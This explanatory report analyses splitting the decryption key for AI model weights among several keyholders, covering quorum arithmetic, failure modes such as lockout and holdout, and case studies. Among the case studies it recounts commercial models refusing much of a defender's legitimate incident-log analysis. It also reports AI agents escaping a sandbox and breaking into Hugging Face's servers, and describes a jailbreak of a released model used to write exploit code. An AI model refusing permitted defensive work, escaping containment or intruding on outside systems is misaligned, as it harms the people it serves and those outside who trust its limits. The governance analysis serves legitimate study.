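# Holdouts, lockout and deadlock when several keyholders must approve access to AI model weights

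## How a split key gives keyholders a veto over model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model, with or without the safeguards its developer built in. A developer can encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several people or organisations, the keyholders, so that decrypting the weights requires a fixed number of them, the quorum, to act together. The main aim of proposals for such schemes is to prevent a few people at the top of an AI company, or a single government, from taking sole control of a very capable model. But keyholders can also block legitimate work, because they may lose their shares of the key, want something in return for consent, act under someone else's control or disagree.

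### What the key protects

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights from theft. It focused on weights because nearly everything that makes a frontier model expensive is concentrated in them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text.

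The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but the key that encrypts them is tiny. *Tessera* (2026), a hardware design for running models on small devices, shows the usual pattern. The developer generates a random 256-bit (32-byte) key for each model and encrypts the weights with it using AES, a standard cipher. The developer then encrypts the key so that only a secure area inside one particular chip can recover it. The chip passes the key directly to its decryption circuit, where the main processor can't reach it. Whoever controls the key effectively controls the model. In this design one developer holds the whole key, while a split-key scheme divides it among several keyholders.

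Splitting the key gives keyholders a veto only if the key protects every copy of the weights. RAND pointed out that one less secure copy elsewhere defeats an otherwise complete defence. The weights must also stay protected while the model runs, because a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. The usual way to do this is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data in use even from the machine's operator.

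*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the case for applying such protections to a developer's own leaders. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, because AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation coups have always needed. A company's leaders could train models to be secretly loyal to them, or keep for themselves a version without the usual refusals. Ordinary security focuses on outside threats such as hackers and spies, but Davidson and colleagues see senior executives, who may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them, as the greatest threat. They therefore argue that security must hold against "even the most senior insiders". They suggest, among other measures, requiring several parties to give permission before anyone uses a model without guardrails.

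They concede that many such measures would slow work down, and that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. A split key addresses the second problem because a chief executive who can rescind a policy or dismiss a security officer still cannot compute the key from too few shares.

### Shamir's scheme, worked through

Chum, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *S3CDM*, trace the formal idea to two independent papers of 1979, by Adi Shamir and George Blakley. Both solved the same problem: give each of *n* people a share of a secret so that any *k* of them can recover it and fewer than *k* cannot. Shamir's method uses polynomials, and *FLSSM* (2025) gives its general form. A dealer picks a prime number *p* larger than the secret *s*, then picks random coefficients and forms

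f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p).

Each keyholder gets one point on this curve, and the secret is the curve's value at zero, f(0). Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k*−1, so any *k* keyholders can combine their points to compute f(0).

Take a secret of 5, three keyholders and a quorum of two. The polynomial is then a line. Let the prime be 17 and the random slope 3:

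f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. (None of these reaches 17, so the remainder changes nothing yet; a fourth keyholder would receive f(4) = 17, which becomes 0.) Every pair recovers the secret:

- Keyholders 1 and 2 see a rise of 3 in one step. Going back one step from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5.
- Keyholders 2 and 3 also see a rise of 3 in one step. Going back two steps from 11 gives 11 − 6 = 5.
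- Keyholders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, hence a slope of 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.

On her own, keyholder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. If the secret were 5, the slope would be 3, and if the secret were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which also leaves 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share. The same holds for any number of shares below the quorum, as *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) states in general terms, so more computing power does not help. For a real 256-bit key, the dealer uses a much larger prime.

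This guarantee stops *k*−1 conspirators from opening the weights, but it also locks out *k*−1 honest keyholders when the others have lost their shares.

The guarantee also requires that the key is actually split and that nobody keeps a whole copy. In the basic scheme that Chum and colleagues describe, the dealer sends out the shares and then discards the secret. A dealer who keeps a copy can use it without anyone's consent. Some systems never split a key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), on the custody of blockchain assets, describes a common product in which a rule engine counts valid approvals and signs the transaction with a single master key once there are enough. Anyone who compromises the engine and its master key can bypass the quorum. To the approvers, this looks much like a split key. An AI company that announced "any use of the weights needs six approvals"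 could be describing either arrangement, but only a real split would stop an administrator who controls the engine.

### How many people it takes to block

If *m* of the *n* keyholders do not act, the other *n*−*m* can open the weights only if they number at least *k*. Access therefore fails when *m* is larger than *n*−*k*, so the smallest group that can block access has *n*−*k*+1 members.

In a scheme with *n* keyholders, the number needed to open the weights and the number needed to block access always add up to *n*+1. If the scheme requires one more person to open the weights, blocking access therefore takes one fewer.

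| Scheme | Needed to open (k) | Enough to block (n−k+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

If any *k* of *n* keyholders can open the weights, *n*−*k*+1 of them can block access by refusing. Blocking takes no more people than opening when *k* is more than half of *n*, as it nearly always will be in a scheme meant as a veto. With a quorum of half or fewer, two groups with no member in common could each open the weights, so one group's refusal would not stop the other. Under a four-of-nine scheme, for example, four keyholders could open the model while the other five objected.

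Blocking is easier than the table suggests. Six keyholders must agree to the same request at the same time to open the weights, but the four who block it don't have to agree on anything or even know of each other. For example, one might be ill, another might have a broken device, and two might object for unrelated reasons.

### Six of nine countries

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026) sets out a concrete plan for keyholders outside the developer. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found a joint project to build it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the note considers essential to the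 supply of advanced chips. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, give a part to each founding country and allow decryption only when two thirds of them agree. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, gives Shamir's scheme as an example of how to do this.

Two thirds of nine is six, so any four countries can block access. The rule's stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for instance by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. On paper it does so, since the United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights. The rule also has consequences that the note does not state. The Five Eyes countries cannot open the weights without at least one of the four chip countries, so those four can block access together. Six of the eight other founders could also open the weights over American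 objections. Votes in the project follow investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of them, so those six could have enough keys to open the weights without a majority of the votes.

The weak point is physical, because half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and weights have to be decrypted to run. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that security staff from AI developers helped to shape, that the makers of commercial confidential-computing hardware do not count physical attacks among the threats they defend against. Once a quorum has released the weights to a data centre, the absent keyholders are relying on chips that were not designed to withstand physical attack by the government that controls the building. As another check, Forethought proposes kill switches in the data centres, available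 to the leadership of every founding member. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought grants that the United States might not accept these and offers a milder variant in which each country owns a fraction of the processors and can destroy only its own.

The author calls the note work in progress, does not plan to continue the research, and reports being more hesitant about an international project than when first writing it. The note is best read as a worked design, and it is useful because it gives specific numbers.

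### Splitting the model instead of the key

Earlier work tried to share control without a key. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether several parties could train a model so that each had to consent to every pass through it, in training and in use. Cryptography already offered two ways to compute on hidden numbers. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate on encrypted data, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate on shares that none of them can read alone. Both required too much computation to be practical. By the figures the paper cites, homomorphic encryption took more than 1,000 times the normal work per multiplication, and multiparty computation took more than 24 times.

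Their alternative was to split the model between keyholders. Alice holds the first layer of the network and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the training data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. He completes the calculation, measures the error, works out how each layer should change, and sends Alice the corrections she needs to update hers. The model stops working if either of them stops cooperating, so this is an *n*-of-*n* quorum with a blocking group of one.

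The protection is weaker than Shamir's, because each party holds a working piece of the model and can try to rebuild what is missing. Martic and colleagues measured how much training that takes. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, erased part of each network, usually a single layer, and retrained it. In many settings, recovering full performance took about 40 per cent of the original training, and lower levels of performance often came back much faster. The type and position of the missing parameters mattered more than their number, which made little difference. Game-playing agents were harder to restore than classifiers, partly because an agent with a missing layer can no longer generate useful experience to learn from. Restoring them was much easier when the experimenters kept recordings of earlier play for them to use.

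These figures are upper bounds, because the paper tests only a few retraining methods and says faster ones probably exist. Its networks were also tiny beside current language models, so the 40 per cent figure should not be applied to a frontier system. The more durable finding is that the remaining parties in a split model can do without a missing one if they retrain enough. The amount of retraining needed measures how well the scheme resists a party that wants to cheat, and also how much work an honest party would need to recover after a partner lost its piece or refused to go on. With a split key, a group smaller than the quorum cannot recover the key at all.

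In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) found relatively little prior work on model splitting for shared control. They noted that a similar technique, SplitNN, is mainly used for data privacy. They put the slowdown from state-of-the-art encrypted deep learning at about 100 times. They described a third approach as still hypothetical. In it, the parties would load an agreed program into secure hardware that proves to each of them what it is running.

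Splitting only the key avoids the slowdown, because the model runs at close to normal speed once the quorum has unlocked it. Security then depends on the hardware that receives the key. In mid-2024, RAND judged that confidential computing was not ready for production and recommended developing special security modules for machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) still listed a tamper-proof module for weights as something to design and build. The industry, government and civil-society leaders consulted for the paper ranked the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

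### Colleagues and outsiders

Multi-party approval can require two employees of the same company to act together, or it can let someone outside the company refuse access. The software may look the same in both cases, but the first arrangement restrains individual employees, while the second restrains the company as a whole.

Approval by two employees is better established in security guidance. RAND defines five security levels and introduces multiparty authorization at the third, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft covers the fifth and highest level, ask for dual authorization of critical operations on the most sensitive models and two-person integrity in the rooms that house them. The developer vets the people involved, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the buildings. Two-person approval protects well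 against one corrupt engineer or a spy with one engineer's password, but much less against a chief executive who employs both approvers and can replace them.

The leadership cannot dismiss an outside keyholder. A law can create a similar power without cryptography. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress give the board of a government-run project binding authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Such a board depends on the staff who run the machines to obey its refusal, whereas a keyholder's refusal takes effect without their obedience. But if a court finds a keyholder's refusal unlawful, it still has to get somebody with a share to act.

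As of October 2026, public documents do not establish which of these arrangements AI developers use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking in April 2025, lists limiting the number of people who can access model weights unilaterally as desirable. That is an aim, and it concerns approval inside the company. The RAND levels are recommendations, and the Thiergart and colleagues text is version 0.1 of a draft from March 2026. No frontier developer is publicly known to have given key shares to outsiders. This is only moderate evidence that none has, because companies have good reason to keep the details of weight security private, and RAND advises them to treat such details as sensitive at its higher levels.

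### Five ways for access to fail

Five types of cause, alone or in combination, can keep a request for the weights from reaching its quorum. The examples use the six-of-nine rule.

| Kind | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Too few keyholders are able to act. | Four countries stored their shares on the same model of device, and a fault wipes all four. |
| Holdout | A keyholder who is able to act withholds consent to gain something. | Five countries consent, three are unreachable, and the ninth wants a larger allocation of chips first. |
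| Capture | Someone else controls a keyholder's decisions through bribery, threat, legal order or intrusion. | A foreign intelligence service blackmails the officials who hold four of the shares. |
| Deadlock | Able keyholders disagree and no side can assemble a quorum. | Five countries want to retrain the model before further use, four want to run it as it is, and each plan needs six. |
| Principled refusal | Keyholders refuse for the reasons the veto was created to serve. | Four countries refuse because the host government wants a copy without safeguards for use against its opponents. |

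The scheme works as intended only in the last row. Capture differs from the other rows because someone who controls six keyholders can open the weights as well as keep them shut.

The five cases look alike from outside because the system that assembles the key registers only how many valid shares have arrived for a request, and in every row that number is five or lower. The reasons for the missing shares are known mainly to the keyholders, who often have cause to misreport them. A country bargaining for chips will do better to cite safety. An official under blackmail may be too frightened to mention it. A ministry that has lost its share may claim to have doubts about the request rather than admit carelessness, while a small country with a real objection to a powerful ally's plan may find it easier to plead a technical fault. Four missing shares can also have four different explanations,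 in which case no single label for the failure is correct.

Some evidence narrows the possibilities. A keyholder who took part in a successful opening last week probably still has a working share, so lockout is unlikely in their case. Written reasons also help distinguish an objection tied to a failed safety test, which should lapse when the model passes, from a demand for chips, which has no connection with the request. But a demand for an outside audit could come from a keyholder who is conscientious, stalling, or being blackmailed by someone who wants delay.

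The label matters because each case has a different remedy. Lost shares need to be replaced, and a captured official needs protection or a successor. If a keyholder refuses on principle, the weights should stay locked. A leader who wants access therefore has an incentive to call a principled refusal a lockout, the only failure for which issuing new shares looks like harmless maintenance. If that leader also decides which label applies, he can override the keyholders' veto whenever he wants.

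## What stops when access to the weights is refused

A refusal by the keyholders does not immediately affect a model that is already running. The decrypted weights are already in the servers' memory, and the servers can use that copy to answer requests for as long as they stay on. They need the key again only when they next load the weights. How much a veto disrupts therefore depends on which operations require a quorum and how soon the next one is needed.

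### How a refusal takes effect

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, every load needs the quorum's consent, and a blocking group begins to refuse. Users notice nothing that day, but copies then drop out as servers crash or engineers restart them to install updates, and none of those copies can be reloaded. If each copy restarts on average once every 50 days (an invented figure), at random and independently of the others, the share still running after *t* days is e^(−t/50), or about 70 per cent after 18 days and half after 35. A power cut at the data centre would end the service at once. A developer that expected the refusal could put off updates to keep its copies running longer, though this would weaken security.

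Few developers would accept a service that loses capacity whenever keyholders are away. A standing approval, meaning a quorum's permission for a stated use over a stated period, avoids this. Secure hardware keeps a working key for, say, 90 days and releases it to approved servers whenever they restart, so the quorum meets once a quarter. But a keyholder who changes their mind the day after signing may have to wait 90 days for a refusal to take effect, and until then everyone depends on the hardware to release the key only for the stated use.

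The approval also needs a rule for what happens when it expires. The service stops if the servers must then erase the weights from memory, but declines slowly, as described above, if expiry only prevents new loads. Opening renewal 30 days before expiry would give the keyholders that long to settle a dispute or replace a lost share before any user is affected.

### Operations and the delays they can tolerate

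The delays below are rough judgements based on each operation's purpose, not measurements. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small dataset, to change how a model behaves.

| Operation | Tolerable delay | Who is harmed by a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting one server after a fault | Days with spare servers, minutes without | Users whose requests slow down or fail |
| Restarting the whole service after an outage | Minutes to hours | All customers, and the people who depend on them |
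| Loading the weights onto more servers | Days to weeks | Customers waiting for capacity, and the developer |
| Retraining to fix a dangerous behaviour | Hours to days if the model stays in use, weeks if it is off | People exposed to the behaviour, or customers without the model |
| Giving outside evaluators access | Days after an incident, weeks before a release | Regulators and the public, who have to judge without the findings |
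| Fine-tuning for a new product | Weeks | The developer and its customers |
| Copying to a new site | Weeks to months, but hours if the present site is in danger | The developer, and every user if the only copy is lost |
| Export to another organisation | Months | The intended recipient |

The most urgent operations can usually be reversed. If a quorum wrongly allows a restart, an operator can switch the servers off again, but nobody can recall an exported copy. Restarts therefore suit a standing approval, while export and copying to a new site suit a fresh quorum decision each time. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Commercially it can usually wait, and an insider could use it to strip out safeguards or train in a secret loyalty, but developers also use it to repair the model.

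A single key cannot enforce these distinctions, because it decrypts the weights for any purpose. A scheme that allows restarts but blocks exports therefore depends on confidential computing as much as on the keyholders.

### Repairs and outside tests

A veto can hold up work that would make the model safer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to IT Brief UK, which appears to describe the same episode, OpenAI halted access, studied what had happened and wrote new tests based on it. It then strengthened the model's alignment over long tasks, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and put the model back into restricted use. Strengthening alignment ordinarily means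 further training, which changes the weights. If the key to the weights had been split, OpenAI could have paused the model without any keyholder's share, but it would probably have needed a quorum to repair it.

A second incident that month led OpenAI to close a model to its own researchers. During a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of their environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update that it had since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That protects against a repeat, but anyone who wants to rerun the prototype to learn why it behaved as it did must first have it decrypted. OpenAI did not say in the update who could do that.

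Outside investigators work to tighter schedules than the developer's own staff. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. If finding a quorum had taken two days, they would have lost a third of their time. The same delay would matter much less in a full inquiry, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

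Many tests need only ordinary user access to a running model. Evaluators who want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings need the weights, or a developer who will use the weights for them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and notes that there is no agreement on how much is adequate. It adds that the European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office require access to general-purpose models. A developer that had given key shares to outsiders could then be obliged to give a regulator access that it had no power to provide. Keyholders could prevent much of this trouble by signing a standing approval for evaluators before anyone knows what the evaluators will find.

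### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two cases from the summer of 2026, neither involving a split key, give some idea of what happens when people lose a model they relied on.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which RUSI quotes, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. It kept its other models available.

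The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

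Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

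The directive had nearly the opposite effect of a keyholder's refusal. It ended public use almost at once but left the weights with Anthropic, and because it applied only to foreign nationals, American staff could keep working with the model and build a fix. If keyholders had refused instead, the public could have kept using the copies already in memory, but engineers who needed to load the weights for a repair would have had to wait. The actual repair might still have gone ahead, because it was a separate classifier, which doesn't change the model's weights and can be tested on a copy that is already running, whereas retraining the model would have required the key.

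Anthropic survived the eighteen days, though that is far longer than the table allows for restoring a whole service. This is weak evidence that customers can do without a frontier model for that long, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few businesses can have come to depend on it, and those that had could use Anthropic's older models instead. A lockout of all a developer's models, after customers had built them into their daily work, would do far more damage.

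### Hugging Face's responders

After the break-in at Hugging Face, its security team had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team first sent the material to leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands and malicious code. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download its weights, so Hugging Face could run the model on its own servers, which also avoided sending stolen credentials outside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days the team would usually have expected.

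In a later report, the company identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) relates that they had refused "a large part of that work", though not all of it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the same reporter for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The company's disclosure is more restrained and states that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

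Hugging Face needed a provider to relax the safeguards for one user with a good reason. It did not need anyone else's weights in readable form. According to *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to share data under controls, the difficulty was that the provider could not verify that the logs came from the victim's own systems. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and nobody had to hand over any weights. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* favours this kind of controlled allocation over removing the safeguards for everyone.

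Some split-key proposals would require several parties to approve any use of a model without its usual safeguards. A request like Hugging Face's would then reach the keyholders during an attack, when a delay of a few hours matters. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident. Keyholders could also prepare ahead by giving named security teams standing approval to use a less restricted version, once the developer has checked who they are.

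### Emergencies that call for stopping and for opening

When a running model is doing harm, people need to end its tasks, cut its network connection or switch off the servers. None of this requires a key, so calling something an emergency does not settle whether anyone should open the weights. If a keyholder had responded to the attack on Hugging Face by refusing to let the weights be loaded again, the attacking agents would have kept running.

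Other emergencies do require the weights. A data centre may fail and take down a service that hospitals use, or a flood may threaten the only site that holds a copy. A developer may also need to retrain a model that it cannot safely withdraw. The argument for emergency access is strongest in these situations, because waiting for the quorum prolongs the harm.

Many incidents begin as the first sort and turn into the second, as with the model that OpenAI paused, repaired and brought back. Once a model is off, the repair is usually no longer urgent, because the model can do no further damage and waiting for the keyholders only prolongs the loss of service. A developer that asks for emergency access to fix a dangerous model should therefore have to explain why it cannot switch the model off first. Sometimes it will have a good reason. If thieves have copied the weights, for example, switching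 off the developer's own servers does not affect the stolen copy, and the developer's engineers may need the original weights to work out a defence.

### Letting fewer people stop than start

Because a mistaken stop is usually cheaper than a mistaken start, a scheme could let two keyholders halt a model that takes six to open. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *D* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when

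pH > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D / (D + H).

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify stopping. Six of nine people are unlikely to agree to stop on such weak evidence, and the evidence may reach only one or two of them in time.

A small group is also quicker to assemble. Suppose each of nine keyholders has an even chance of answering a call within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that at least six answer is about 25 per cent, and the chance that at least two answer is about 98 per cent.

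None of this helps if nobody notices the danger. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, and OpenAI's employees did not begin to see signs that an agent had escaped until the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, according to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites. Even a single person with a stop button would have had no reason to press it before then.

The main objection to making a model easy to stop is that it gives a small group of keyholders a veto. Under the six-of-nine rule, it takes four keyholders to block access. But if any two can stop the model, they can block it by stopping it again after every restart. In general, if *s* keyholders can stop a model as often as they like under a *k*-of-*n* rule, the number needed to block it is *s* or *n*−*k*+1, whichever is smaller. Anyone who wants to shut the model down by bribery or threats therefore has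 fewer people to reach. Where one keyholder can act alone, as with the kill switches that Forethought would give each founding country, they need to reach only one.

The risk of an honest mistake also grows with the number of keyholders who can stop the model alone. If each of nine keyholders has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, a rule that lets any one of them stop the model produces at least one needless stop in about 17 per cent of years. Requiring two keyholders reduces that to at most 1.3 per cent and keeps the 98 per cent chance of a quick response. On these figures, requiring two is much better than requiring one, but the advantage shrinks if the same rumour alarms several keyholders, and disappears if one outsider controls both of the people who act.

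The Fable 5 directive shows how much a party can do when it can easily stop a deployment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that one department halted the product with a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. It warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government used it across the industry.

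When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated research teams and a share of its computing power. It presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of joint work, and there is no public proof that the government demanded them as a condition of ending the controls. Even so, a company has good reason to please whoever can shut off its products. Bove lists another possible shutdown among the risks to Anthropic's planned share offering.

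Time limits can answer much of the objection. Two of the nine keyholders might be allowed to stop a model for 72 hours, with four needed to extend the stop. Four can already block access to the weights, so the only new power is the two keyholders' temporary stop. The rules would also have to prevent the same two from repeating it on the same evidence. A leadership set on running a dangerous model could wait out the 72 hours, but only if fewer than four keyholders shared the concern, and that would be too few to block access to the weights either.

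Restarting the model needs as much care as stopping it. Switching off the servers clears the weights from memory, so somebody has to decrypt them again. If that takes a new quorum, and four of the nine shares have gone missing unnoticed, a 72-hour pause ordered by two people keeps the model offline until someone can restore the quorum. A standing approval that survives the pause would let the servers reload the weights without a new quorum until the approval expired.

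## Lockout: when key shares are lost or unusable

A lockout happens when too many key shares are lost or stop working, even if no one is in dispute or acting in bad faith. In November 2025, a single lost key ruined an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who design schemes for splitting keys.

### The cryptologists' election

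The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) announced an election for three directors and four officers. Members voted through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser and adds up the ballots without decrypting them one by one. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and decrypting the total required all of their keys. In a later statement, which Peter Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list, the association explained that it required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

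Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. As Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (2025), the association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, then the association's president. The association also promised written procedures for trustees and changed its rule so that two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The rerun presumably produced a result, because a March 2026 press release from RSAC (2026), which runs a large security conference, named Allison Bishop, vice-president before the vote, as president.

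In *REACTIVE*, a paper on election trustees, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain how Helios divides a key. Each trustee generates a secret number, and the decryption key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody ever computes. If there are three trustees, two of them cannot work out the sum without breaking the encryption. The paper calls this even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one number is enough to lose the key.

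The missing share would have looked the same on the public election page if a trustee had refused to decrypt. The public learned from Yung and the association that the key had been lost.

The new rule would have saved the election, but it lets any two trustees decrypt the votes without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent. heise online's *WTF* described the change as a slight weakening of security. Some commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) thought it defeated the purpose. One of them proposed requiring three of five trustees instead, so that abuse would still take three people but the votes could be decrypted even if two keys were lost.

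Helios does not itself support decryption by two of three trustees, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode about the failure. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple way to get the same effect. Three trustees sit round a table, and each gives a copy of their number to the person on the left. Each trustee then holds two of the three numbers, so any two trustees together hold all three.

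### The odds when losses are independent

Suppose each keyholder has the same probability *q* of losing their share in a given year, and one keyholder's loss makes no other loss more likely. The probability that exactly *i* of the *n* shares go missing is C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders out of *n*. Lockout takes at least *n*−*k*+1 losses, so

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n−k+1 to n.

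Compromise means that one thief or conspiracy gains control of enough shares to open the weights, which takes at least *k* of them. If *c* is the probability that this happens to any one share, then

P(compromise) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

In a two-of-three scheme with *q* at 5 per cent, exactly two shares go missing with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125, and all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. The probability of lockout is the sum, 0.00725, or about 0.73 per cent. The table also sets *c* at 5 per cent so the two columns can be compared.

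| Scheme | Lockout | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.0033% | 0.0033% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.064% | 0.00012% (about 1 in 870,000) |
| 9 of 9 | 37% | about 1 in 500 billion |

On these figures, the IACR's change made lockout about 20 times less likely and compromise 58 times more likely. A three-of-five rule would have made both less likely than two of three did. Compromise would still have been nine times as likely as under the original rule, because five trustees include ten possible trios that could collude instead of one.

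The 5 per cent is an assumption, and there is little evidence for a better figure. The IACR's record gives a very rough check. According to its bylaws, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, it used paper ballots through 2008. If it then held one electronic election a year with three trustees each time, about 50 trustees have served and one is publicly known to have lost a key, or about 2 per cent per trustee per election. The true rate could be higher, since a trustee who lost a key but had a backup would have had no reason to announce it.

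The figures also hold only if somebody finds and replaces lost shares every year. If nobody checks for ten years, each share has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, and the chance of lockout in a six-of-nine scheme rises to 52 per cent. With a yearly check and prompt replacement, the chance of lockout over ten years is about 0.64 per cent.

### Losses that come together

*Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers, divides failures into random faults, honest human mistakes, software errors and malicious acts. The formula fits random faults best, since a memory chip wearing out in one country doesn't affect a chip in another. It fits software errors badly, because every copy of a program has the same bug. It also fits malicious acts badly, because someone who wants to cause a lockout will look for whatever the keyholders have in common.

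Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically run identical software, often on machines the organiser gives them. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens operated devices with software already installed, and the election administrator then locked the devices in safes that he or she controlled. The organisers also copied the keys to thumb drives, in case a device broke, and stored the drives in the same safe. Although the scheme needed only some of the trustees' keys, a fire or a jammed door could have made all of them and their backups unavailable.

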